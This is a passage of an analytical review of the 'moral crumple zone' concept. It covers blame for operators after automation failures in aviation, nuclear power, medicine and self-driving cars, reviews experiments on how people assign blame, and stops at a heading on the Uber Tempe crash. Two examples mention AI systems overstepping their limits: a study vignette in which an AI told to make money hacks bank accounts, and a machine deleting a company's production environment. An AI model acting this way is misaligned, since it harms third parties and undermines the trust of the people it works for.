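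## The moral crumple zone defined

When Boeing answered questions about the MAX crashes by pointing to procedures the pilots had not completed, it drew attention to people who had no say in how MCAS worked. Elish calls someone in that position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by folding up in a collision and absorbing the force. In Elish's comparison, the operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame for an accident.

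### The wording of 2016 and 2019

Elish presented the idea at a workshop in Miami in April 2016. According to the University of Miami School of Law's summary, *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, the human in a robotic system may become, by accident or on purpose, a part "intended to bear the brunt of the moral and legal penalties" when the system fails.

The published article is Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*. There the concept describes how people can hold the wrong person responsible, so that responsibility is "misattributed to a human actor who had limited control" over an automated or autonomous system. The word "intended" has gone, which removes a contradiction, since nobody intends an accident. The article also adds that a moral crumple zone "protects the integrity of the technological system", and that the nearest operator pays for this protection. (Elish posted a preprint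 in 2016 and revised it in March 2019, so its abstract now has the later wording.)

The definition comes down to three conditions:

- Limited control: the person could only partly influence what the automated system did.
- Disproportionate blame: the person receives more blame than that amount of control would justify.
- Protected reputation: people go on thinking of the technology as sound, because the failure has a human explanation.

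A moral crumple zone can form without anyone planning it, but a company could also create one deliberately. Elish describes a 2015 proposal from Tesla under which a car driving itself would change lanes only after the driver clicked the turn signal. The click would make the lane change the driver's decision, even though the car had chosen it.

### Autopilots in court

The idea grew out of *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), a history of autopilots that compared decades of enthusiasm for automatic flight with the lawsuits that followed accidents. A 1916 headline announced a device that made airships "foolproof". In 1947 a US military aircraft crossed the Atlantic under automatic control, and *Time* reported that most of the crew played cards and read books while "the Brain" flew.

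On the whole, courts did not hold the Brain's makers responsible for its failures, though the makers might have expected this if the Brain was flying. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiff argued that a crew had switched off the autopilot by accident because the switch had no guard. The court found for the manufacturer, Bendix, reasoning that a warning in the equipment manual served as a guard. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aircraft crashed in the turbulence behind a jet. The court blamed the pilot, partly because he had not engaged the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence.

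Some courts have ruled against airlines or manufacturers instead. In 1968 a California appeals court ruled for a passenger injured by a malfunctioning autopilot, and said that the airline had to prove the cause was unknown and unpreventable. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the aircraft manufacturer Piper in a case where there was evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. Such evidence seldom survives a crash, and two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs very rarely win against autopilot makers.

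Elish and Hwang call the early cases mixed. The cases show that courts applied existing law to autopilots without asking much about the people who had designed them, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Cases in which an airline paid damages don't show a person absorbing blame. The pilot in *Klein* was flying without the autopilot, so he had more control than the definition allows.

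Not every rule of this kind treats the operator unfairly. In 1969 a New Jersey driver contested a speeding ticket by arguing that the cruise control had been driving. The court held that a motorist who hands control of the car to an automatic device is still driving it. The driver had chosen to use the device and could have braked at any time, so it is hard to see him as a victim.

### Three Mile Island

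The first case in Elish's article is the 1979 nuclear accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a reactor core stays hot after a shutdown and still needs cooling. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

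The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full while water was escaping elsewhere. Surrounded by alarms, they concluded there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of it melted.

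The operators, acting on misleading information, had therefore made the accident much worse. Managers had also contributed. They had kept the reactor running even though they knew the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and they had told workers to test valves and document the tests in a way that saved time and money.

Less than two weeks after the accident, the front page of the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story in May opened with the operators, whose confusion about the state of the reactor had let a small accident grow into a serious one. The story explained only at the end that the plant was especially hard to control and that control rooms were often poorly designed.

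That autumn, a presidential commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, reported that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if not for human failures. AIP's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* put the commission's phrase in its headline. The commission used "people" to mean the managers and regulators of nuclear power as well as the operators, and one of its main recommendations was better design for the people in control rooms. A reader who saw only the headline would probably have thought it meant just the operators.

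The simpler story was still circulating in 1999, when the journalist Mike Gray said in a television documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had not intervened.

Three Mile Island clearly meets the condition of limited control, and the early headlines are good evidence of disproportionate blame. It is less clear whether the technology's reputation was protected. The commission described the equipment favorably, but the accident badly damaged public confidence in nuclear power.

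### Air France 447 in the press

BEA's report on Air France 447 covered the iced probes, the unhelpful displays and the limited training, as well as the pilots' mistakes. CNN's July 2012 story was headlined "Final Air France crash report says pilots failed to react swiftly". It mentioned the ice, but mainly as the start of a sequence in which the crew lost "cognitive control" of the situation. It reported only in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing and had begun to replace the probes.

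Elish contrasts this with a 1986 newspaper article about the Airbus A320, the first airliner in which computers carried the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. An aviation expert promised that the aircraft would be smart enough to protect its passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Before the aircraft flew, journalists credited its computers with keeping it safe, but a later story about a crash focused mainly on the pilots.

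CNN narrowed the report's focus, but BEA had already partly done so. The phrase about cognitive control is BEA's own, and five of the six causes it listed concern the crew. A reporter who summarised that list faithfully would have written a similar story. Coverage also varied. The Christian Science Monitor considered the report unexpectedly harsh on the air safety establishment. Elish presents the CNN story as typical but does not count similar stories.

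### The pilot in command

Elish also identifies two mechanisms in aviation that direct blame towards pilots regardless of press coverage. One is a US regulation, 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), under which the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. The wording has stayed the same for decades and makes no allowance for how much of the flying a computer does. Elish and Hwang read it as holding pilots responsible whether or not they use the autopilot, and also when false information from the autopilot leads them to act wrongly. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) describes pilots under this arrangement as "largely totemic humans" whose main role becomes absorbing blame.

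There is a good case for the rule, because someone has to decide in an emergency, and the same regulation lets the pilot in command break any other rule in that part of the code as far as the emergency requires. But authority to decide does not give the pilot control over the software. A captain in the position of Lion Air 610's would have had full authority over the flight without knowing about the system that was pushing the nose down.

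The regulation assigns a duty, but a court, an investigator or a journalist still has to decide whether a pilot is to blame for a crash. It also cannot explain the blame after Air France 447, because the American rule did not apply to a French aircraft over the Atlantic, although international rules give captains a similar role. The rule also assigns the duty to only one pilot. Speciale and Venhuizen note in *The Pilot in Command and the FARs* that the regulations often leave open who that is when there is more than one pilot in the cockpit. The Air France captain was resting when the emergency began, and much of the criticism concerned the two copilots.

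### What an autopilot has to do to pass

The other mechanism is the way regulators certify autopilots. FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the current guidance for airliners, sets out how a manufacturer can test what happens when one fails:

1. The testers introduce a fault under the most critical flight conditions.
2. They wait until a pilot could be expected to recognise the problem from the aircraft's movement, an instrument or an alarm.
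3. They wait a further three seconds if the aircraft is climbing, cruising or descending, or one second if it is manoeuvring or approaching a runway.
4. The pilot then takes over, and must be able to return to normal flight without a dangerous manoeuvre or excessive force on the controls.

Elish cites FAA guidance for smaller aircraft that uses the same times. She argues that an autopilot that hands over control within these limits has worked correctly under the terms of its certification. If the aircraft then crashes, the certified system has not malfunctioned, so the human is the only part that can have failed. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected and sounded an alarm, as its designers intended.

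The three seconds run from when the pilot recognises the fault, not from when it occurs. The FAA accepts that in cruise a slow sideways drift may go unrecognised for a significant period. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported the figures. A 1968 FAA circular justified them on the grounds that operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. But the vigilance studies that Bainbridge relied on suggest that people cannot keep up such monitoring for long.

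Elish goes too far, however, in writing that no certification covers the interaction between automation and pilots. In its guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to use a representative range of pilots when checking for errors and confusion. A separate rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably and, as far as practicable, to help crews manage the mistakes they can reasonably be expected to make. Europe adopted this rule in 2006 and the United States in 2013.

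The claim is closer to the truth for older designs, including the A330, which entered service in the 1990s. In the Federal Register (1999), the FAA acknowledged that pilots and autopilots could interact in hazardous ways and said it had asked a working group to review the certification rule. The newer rule on cockpit equipment still has gaps. It exempts skill-related errors in manual flying, which would probably include the Air France pilot's first movements of the stick. According to the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), minor changes to an existing flight deck also do not trigger the rule. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, commented at the time that most certification projects were changes to existing aircraft.

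Elish's argument about the only part left to fail holds only if every failure must belong to a part. An investigator who allows for coordination failures can find the autopilot compliant without concluding that the pilot was the problem. BEA's working group on human factors came close to this view when it asked whether the cockpit had given the crew what they needed to respond.

### The Therac-25

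Elish herself offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s. In her account, when technicians entered an incorrect series of commands too quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error, as if it had not, so the technicians repeated the dose. Like the pilots of Air France 447, the technicians were at the controls, but *The New York Times* attributed the harm to a "Computer Mistake" in a 1986 headline, and numerous lawsuits named the manufacturer.

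She suggests several reasons the technicians escaped blame. The accidents came to light slowly, after inquiries had already placed the fault with the manufacturer. The technicians could not know about the overdoses unless patients complained of pain. The machine had also not performed as designed, whereas the systems at Three Mile Island and on Air France 447 had.

Her other cases don't support all of this. The CNN story on Air France 447 appeared three years after the crash and followed a full investigation, so slow inquiries don't reliably protect operators. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve jammed, which was not part of the design. The technicians' ignorance is a better explanation. It is harder to blame someone who had no sign of trouble and no chance to prevent it than a pilot who heard a stall warning for 54 seconds. If this is right, moral crumple zones form around people who had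 some control but not much.

### The drivers behind Google's test cars

Between 2015 and 2017, Google published accident reports for its self-driving test cars. Elish appears to say that Google attributed all but one of the accidents to human drivers, though her sentence contradicts itself. A surprising number were rear-end collisions. She suggests that the test cars may have driven more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected, in which case those drivers were moral crumple zones for a failure of communication between two cars.

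This stretches the definition. The drivers behind could not control Google's software, but they had full control of their own cars, and drivers are generally expected to leave enough room for the car in front to brake unexpectedly. Elish admits that rear-end collisions may simply be common on the stop-and-go streets of Palo Alto. A comparison with human-driven cars on the same streets would help settle the matter, but she does not give one. Even if the test cars did brake oddly, the other drivers would still share the blame with Google.

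| People blamed | Limited control? | Disproportionate blame? | Protected reputation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island operators | Yes, their instruments misled them | Yes, in early headlines | For the equipment, not for nuclear power |
| Air France 447 pilots | Partly, since they could have recovered the aircraft at first | In some coverage | In the coverage Elish quotes |
| 737 MAX pilots | Yes | In statements by Boeing and its defenders | No, regulators grounded the fleet |
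| Therac-25 technicians | Yes | No | No |
| Drivers who hit Google's cars | Not over their own cars | Unclear | Yes |

Boeing's explanation of the first 737 MAX crash became hard to sustain when a second crew crashed on another continent five months later. Blaming operators may protect a technology's reputation after one accident, but it may work poorly after a second, similar one.

### Scapegoats, sponges and gaps

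Several older and newer terms describe similar situations, and the ferry that hit the breakwater can help to separate them.

Elish distinguishes the moral crumple zone from scapegoating because its deflection of responsibility is structural. If the ferry company knew that the autopilot had hidden the engine failure, and concealed the evidence so that the officer would take the blame, he would be a scapegoat. A moral crumple zone requires no such scheme. The officer could end up with the blame because the rules put him in charge of the watch, the autopilot disconnected with an alarm as specified, and reporters wrote about the one person they could name.

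A liability sponge is a person who absorbs legal liability for actions that were spread across a system. Elish and Hwang used this term in 2015, before "moral crumple zone" existed, and Quartz's *When your self-driving car crashes* offers the two as alternatives. But an officer whom newspapers condemned and nobody sued would be a moral crumple zone, not a liability sponge, and the older term implies nothing about the autopilot's reputation. "Liability sink" means much the same as "liability sponge" and appears mainly in writing about medical AI, where a doctor who follows a system's recommendation may be liable for the resulting harm.

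The problem of many hands is that so many people contribute to an outcome that it becomes difficult to hold any of them responsible. In the ferry example, they include the engineers, the buyers, the trainers and the officer. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in 1980, in an article about public officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, using the Therac-25 as an example. She described it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies owning software without accepting liability for it. Elish's concept describes how the nearest operator may absorb responsibility when many hands make it hard to locate.

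A responsibility gap exists when harm is done and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 for machines that learn, because their makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what they do. The ferry's autopilot would not create such a gap, because it followed its programming and its engineers could have foreseen the result. If it had learned to steer in a way that nobody could have anticipated, there might be a gap. People could still blame the officer, and he would then be a moral crumple zone in an accident for which no one was responsible.

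Some writers doubt that many such gaps exist. An article on AIhub argues that calling a failure "autonomous behavior" seems to explain it but leaves out everyone responsible. In its example, a machine deletes a company's production environment, which it could do only because people had designed its training, set its permissions and approved its use. Designers and managers can escape attention whether people blame the machine or the operator.

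### Misattributed by what standard?

The main weakness of Elish's definition is the word "misattributed". Saying that people have blamed the wrong person, or blamed someone too much, requires an account of who deserves the blame, and Elish does not provide one. She writes that her subject is cultural perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and describes the concept as a provocation to rethink how people assign responsibility.

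Her argument relies on the idea that responsibility should match control, which is plausible but not always true. If the ferry officer had been drunk on watch, he would have had even less control in his ten seconds but deserved more blame. People can also accept responsibility for things they cannot fully control, as a captain does by taking command.

One possible fix is to drop the moral claim from the definition and measure the mismatch between the factors investigators list and those a news story mentions. Of the nine contributing factors that KNKT listed for Lion Air 610, two concern flight crews, so a newspaper story that mentioned only the crew would be measurably lopsided. But counting factors treats them all as equally important, and Hulme and colleagues found that analysts of the same accident disagree about which factors to list.

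Another approach is to argue each case from an explicit standard, such as what the person could control and ought to have known. The results may be less tidy than the metaphor. The Air France pilot had a working sidestick and a stall warning, but also displays that misled him. He may deserve some blame, and CNN's headline about pilots who failed to react swiftly was not false. But that kind of coverage gives too little attention to the probes, the displays and the training.

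Elish's choice of cases is a separate problem. She selected Three Mile Island and Air France 447 as well-known accidents in which, she argues, moral crumple zones emerged, and she opens the article with the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. Such cases can show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is or whether automation makes it worse.

One of Elish and Hwang's examples raises doubts about the role of automation, because no computer was involved. In 1934 both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after take-off. Investigators gave the probable cause as pilot error, because the pilot had not tried to use the right fuel tank, even though they also found that the fuel gauge had not worked properly and that supervisors had put the aircraft into service without determining how much fuel it used.

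A fair test would compare the official findings with the press coverage for every accident in some period, whether or not automation was involved. Elish does not attempt this. Experiments are another way to test this, because researchers can describe the same harm to different people and change only whether a human or a machine was in control.

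## Experiments on whom people blame

Most experiments on blame use vignettes, which are short invented stories about an accident. Participants read one and rate how much blame each party deserves, often on a scale from 0 to 100.

### When driver and car both make a mistake

The best-known experiments of this kind are five studies by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), which used stories about car crashes. In most of the stories, a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One driver controls the car, and the other monitors and should step in if the first makes a mistake. Either can be a person or a computer. For example, Tesla's Autopilot drives while a person monitors, and Toyota's Guardian monitors while a person drives.

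In some stories only the monitor makes a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the car would otherwise have missed. The 786 Americans in the first study blamed whoever had swerved. When a person and a computer shared the car, the mean blame rating was 87 for a person who swerved and 84 for a computer that did. The partner who had stayed on course had a mean rating below 20.

In the other stories, the driver mistakenly keeps heading for the pedestrian, and the monitor makes a second mistake by not swerving. The main result comes from these stories. The table shows the mean ratings from the first study in the preprint *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018). The ratings combine answers about blame with answers about who caused the death.

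| Driver and monitor | Rating of the driver | Rating of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 74 | 74 |
| Person and computer | 78 | 53 |
| Computer and person | 57 | 73 |
| Computer and computer | 68 | 69 |

A computer that drove scored 57 when a person monitored it and 68 when another computer did, although it had done exactly the same thing. A computer that monitored scored 53 when the driver was a person and 69 when the driver was another computer. People's scores hardly changed with their partner, ranging from 73 to 78 with a computer and standing at 74 with another person.

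Participants blamed the computer less when a person was involved, but they did not shift that blame onto the person. They rated each party on a separate scale, so the ratings did not have to add up to 100. This result differs from Elish's metaphor, in which the operator absorbs the blame.

The second study added cars with a single driver and found the same pattern. A computer scored 76 when driving alone and 60 when it had a human monitor. Low expectations of computers do not seem to explain this, since participants in the first two studies rated people and computers as about equally competent. Awad and colleagues leave the reason open.

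The size of the effect varied widely. People scored about 17 points more than computers in the first two studies. In the third, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, the gap was under 4 points. It was 11 points in the fourth, which presented the stories as realistic newspaper articles. The fifth repeated this with a representative US sample of 2,000, and the gap fell to 2.6 points, though people still scored higher than computers in 33 of 40 demographic groups.

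Awad and Levine warn that juries may be too lenient towards carmakers and suggest that federal rules might work better than lawsuits. A gap of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale is weak support for that.

### The ability to override

When both the driver and the monitor erred, having the last chance to prevent the death had no consistent effect on blame. Across the five studies, the monitor's blame score ranged from 6.8 points below the driver's to 1.7 points above it, after adjusting for which of them was human.

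Whether the person could override the car seems to matter more. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier experiments in which participants blamed the vehicle or its manufacturer if the car had no steering wheel, pedals or other means of taking over. In one of those experiments, participants held a driver who could take over about as responsible as the driver of an ordinary car.

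Beckers and colleagues then asked whether the driver's ability to use the controls also matters. They gave each of 250 people with driving licences one of five stories, and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed the attention checks. In each story, a car has driven itself without trouble for a long time when it encounters a situation it cannot handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails and the car crashes. Some drivers had been attentive, while others had been reading news or looking for a podcast on the car's screen, or their minds had wandered.

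Participants rated distracted drivers 31 points lower than attentive ones for awareness, and also as less able to take over. But those ratings of ability had no detectable effect on how much responsibility they gave the driver, and distracted drivers scored about 10 points higher for responsibility than attentive ones. The car scored about 65 points lower for responsibility than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points lower. It made no significant difference whether the driver had chosen to look at the screen or had drifted into thoughts about dinner.

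Some of this blame is reasonable, since a driver who decides to read the news is responsible for not seeing the road. Many participants wrote that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have done so. A driver whose mind wandered is harder to blame because, as Bainbridge pointed out, long periods of monitoring make minds wander.

Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants about those effects of monitoring, and 201 of the 250 had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. In the published wording, even the longest daydream lasts only "a few seconds", which may have weakened the comparison between short and long distractions.

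People generally blame a person less as automation increases, but they still assign some blame even when the person has no control. In 2023 Zhai, Wang and Liu found that participants held people less responsible at higher levels of automation, partly because they thought those people had less control. Yet in *Not in Control, but Liable?* (2024), the same researchers found that participants still assigned some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee harm.

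Awad and colleagues found something similar. When a fully automated car failed to avoid a pedestrian, people gave its passenger a blame rating of 33. But they gave an ordinary car or its manufacturer 36 when a human driver made the same mistake, so part of such a rating may only reflect a reluctance to give anyone zero.

A professional role may also keep the blame on people who are not driving. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about hypothetical ambulances whose crews never need to touch the steering wheel or pedals. Asked who would be most responsible for a crash on a non-emergency drive, 21 chose the crew on board, eight the driving system or its manufacturer, and five the fire department. For emergency drives, the numbers were 19, nine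 and six.

Trust in the ambulance was lower for emergency drives, but 30 of the 34 respondents named the same party for both kinds of drive. The 18 who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility on average. These answers are striking because the respondents could be in that crew, but they come from a single station, and the questionnaire did not describe the crash or specify whether anyone could have intervened. Some respondents may have assumed that the crew would still be supervising.

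### Human partners and overseers

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments outside driving, with about 1,800 participants in total. In the experiments' stories, a two-member team at a bank makes a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants, and it is unclear which member caused it. One member is human, and the other is either another human or an AI system. Participants divided responsibility between the two with a single slider from 0 to 100.

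The human's share of responsibility was 7 to about 14 points higher with an AI partner than with a human one. In the second experiment, for example, observers gave the human about 65 points with an AI partner and 51 to 54 with a colleague. Participants who imagined themselves as the human also took on more responsibility with an AI, even though people usually want to avoid blame. In the first experiment, they gave themselves 48 points with an AI and 41 with a colleague, so on average they still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI.

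Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, meaning how independently each team member seemed able to act. Differences in perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points in the second experiment. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so their judgments of responsibility may have influenced their autonomy ratings. The researchers also did not preregister the studies by recording their plans in advance.

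The slider divided blame between only the AI and the human, leaving out the bank and the software's maker, so every point that participants took off the AI went to the human. In Awad and Levine's studies, where each party had a separate scale, similar leniency towards the machine barely raised the human's rating.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how responsible overseers feel when an AI narrows their choices. The 274 participants watched ten videos of a delivery drone, each leading to an emergency such as bad weather or a broken camera. They then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. The AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. A correct action was always available until the last video, in which every action led to a crash.

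Participants with one action left felt less responsible for the crash than any other group, and felt that they had contributed less to it and understood less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change, but their results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. Ratings of the AI's developer did not differ.

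The drone results may also apply to Tesla's 2015 proposal that a driver click the turn signal to let the car change lanes. If they do, a click that only approves the machine's choice does not make drivers feel that the decision is theirs. Adding a second option may be enough to give them that feeling, even if a machine picked both options. Faas and colleagues warn designers against adding "pseudo-choices" for this purpose. They measured only how participants judged themselves, so outsiders might still blame an overseer who had only one button to press.

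### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

Research in medicine has concentrated on whether potential jurors would find a doctor's decision reasonable. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults read about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient after an AI system had given advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added participants in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts. The second study analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

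The patient in the story has ovarian cancer. The AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and the doctor accepts or rejects the advice. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The American means were:

| AI's advice | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

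The most useful comparison is between the two doctors who gave the nonstandard dose. The treatment and the harm were the same, but the doctor who followed the AI scored 5.16 and the one who went against it scored 4.74. The difference was even larger among the German physicians, at about three-quarters of a point, and almost zero among the German laypeople.

In the driving experiments, participants blamed people for failing to override a machine that was wrong, whereas some participants in the study by Tacconelli and colleagues judged a doctor more harshly for overriding a machine that had recommended standard care. But the American participants' average ratings were all above the midpoint of the scale, so even the least popular decision seemed fairly reasonable to them. Participants did not rate the AI, its maker or the hospital, so the study could not show whether blame shifted between them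 and the doctor.

Radiologists disagree about who should be liable for harm from an AI system. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### When the machine takes the blame

In some situations, people blame a person less when a machine is involved. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, had participants exchange text messages with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers and steered the conversation to agreement or failure. Some used an ordinary messaging app, and others used one in which an AI suggested replies. When the conversation failed, participants with the AI app assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to their partner. According to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole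 new spin on virtual communication*, the study involved 113 students. The stakes were low, and neither person had the job of supervising the AI.

A person can also escape much of the blame for serious harm. In one story from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system hacks bank accounts. Participants judged the AI more severely than the user on every measure, including blame and causality. The paper suggests three possible reasons: the AI acted closer in time to the harm, it broke a moral norm while the user did nothing wrong, or participants made assumptions about what each intended or foresaw. The experiment did not test a version with a human assistant, so it cannot show whether people judge an AI more harshly than a person who does the same thing.

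Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* that participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones in all the situations tested, according to a summary in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026). Li and colleagues (2016) found that participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous car crashed than when a human-driven car did.

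These results can be reconciled with Awad and Levine's. People tend to blame machines and their makers more when the machine acts alone or chooses a harmful method that nobody asked for, and less when a person was supposed to catch the mistake and failed to. This explanation is tentative because no single experiment has varied all these conditions, and the studies differ in their stories and scales.

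Even when people blame a machine, they may reassign the blame later because a machine cannot pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

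One participant's answers show the two ways the researchers measured the result:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the company takes the AI's whole share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| If all three shares grow in proportion | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The proportional figures are each share divided by the 85 points not assigned to the AI, times 100. This participant moved blame to the victim and the user by either measure, and even reduced the company's share.

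Blame moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 answers (73%) when the baseline was a company taking the AI's whole share, and in 26 of 95 (27%) when the baseline was proportional growth. The first baseline assumes that a company should answer for everything its AI does, so the second figure is safer evidence of a shift. The second figure may still include some random variation, because no control group answered the same question twice.

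### From a shift in blame to an unfair one

The experiments test only part of Elish's definition. In Awad and Levine's stories, the human monitor faces no late handoff or misleading display, so it is unclear whether the monitor's control was limited. None of the driving experiments measured whether blaming the person made participants think better of the technology.

A difference in ratings also does not show which rating is wrong. Participants gave the same computer 57 points in one car and 68 in another for identical conduct, which looks inconsistent. If a computer cannot deserve blame, 68 was too high, and the 73 points for the human monitor could still be fair. The bank experiments have the same problem, since an equal split between a person and a machine is not obviously right.

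Beckers and colleagues come closest to testing whether blame is unfair, because they state a standard of fairness: a driver's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the car. They directly compare participants' ratings of the two, which assumes that 40 points of responsibility correspond to 40 points of ability. Nobody has shown this, and the comparison does not account for drivers who reduced their own ability by choosing to look at a screen. The study's finding that blame did not fall when ability did is stronger, because it does not require the two scales to match.

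The experiments may also misjudge how much blame operators get after real accidents. Every participant knew that harm had followed, so hindsight bias could have raised the blame ratings for everyone involved. But Awad and Levine told participants about both drivers' mistakes, while news outlets may report mainly the person's, as CNN did with Air France 447.

A better experiment would keep the crash the same and vary how many seconds the driver had to react, whether the display was accurate, and whether participants had read about the limits of human monitoring. If participants still heavily blamed a driver who had almost no control, through no fault of their own, that blame would be hard to defend by any standard that ties blame to control.

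## Whom courts and prosecutors have held responsible

If operators are blamed for accidents involving automation, the decisions of courts and prosecutors should show some of that blame. Criminal courts punish people and require strong proof. Civil courts require weaker proof to make someone pay for the harm, and in some countries they divide fault between the parties by percentage. An accident can also damage someone's reputation without a court case. Criminal, civil and reputational blame can all follow from one accident and fall on different people, as they did the first time a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian.

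### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software was approaching at 45 miles an hour and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to supervise it and take over if necessary.

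NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It kept changing its classification of her. According to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, each change reset the tracking, so the software did not register that she was moving into the car's path. It treated her as a stationary object 1.5 seconds before impact and planned to swerve around her. Moments later it identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan.

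Only hard braking could have helped by then, and Uber had ruled out automatic hard braking in two ways. It had deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. It had also designed its software not to brake hard when a crash was already unavoidable, although braking would have softened the impact. According to Fortune (2019), federal investigators had found earlier that Uber disabled automatic braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Uber relied on the safety driver to step in.

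The car began to slow gently 1.2 seconds before impact and alerted Vasquez a second later, about 0.2 seconds before impact. By then it had tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds. The FAA's autopilot tests, by comparison, allow for a pilot taking up to three seconds to act after recognising a fault.

Vasquez had been looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

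The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers, and insufficient protection against automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention when supervising a machine that usually works. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

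Less than five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of safety drivers in each car to one, while General Motors' Cruise used two, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The NTSB names Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. Elsewhere in its findings, it calls the distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which Uber should have anticipated, but the probable cause statement does not mention this.

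### One defendant for the Tempe crash

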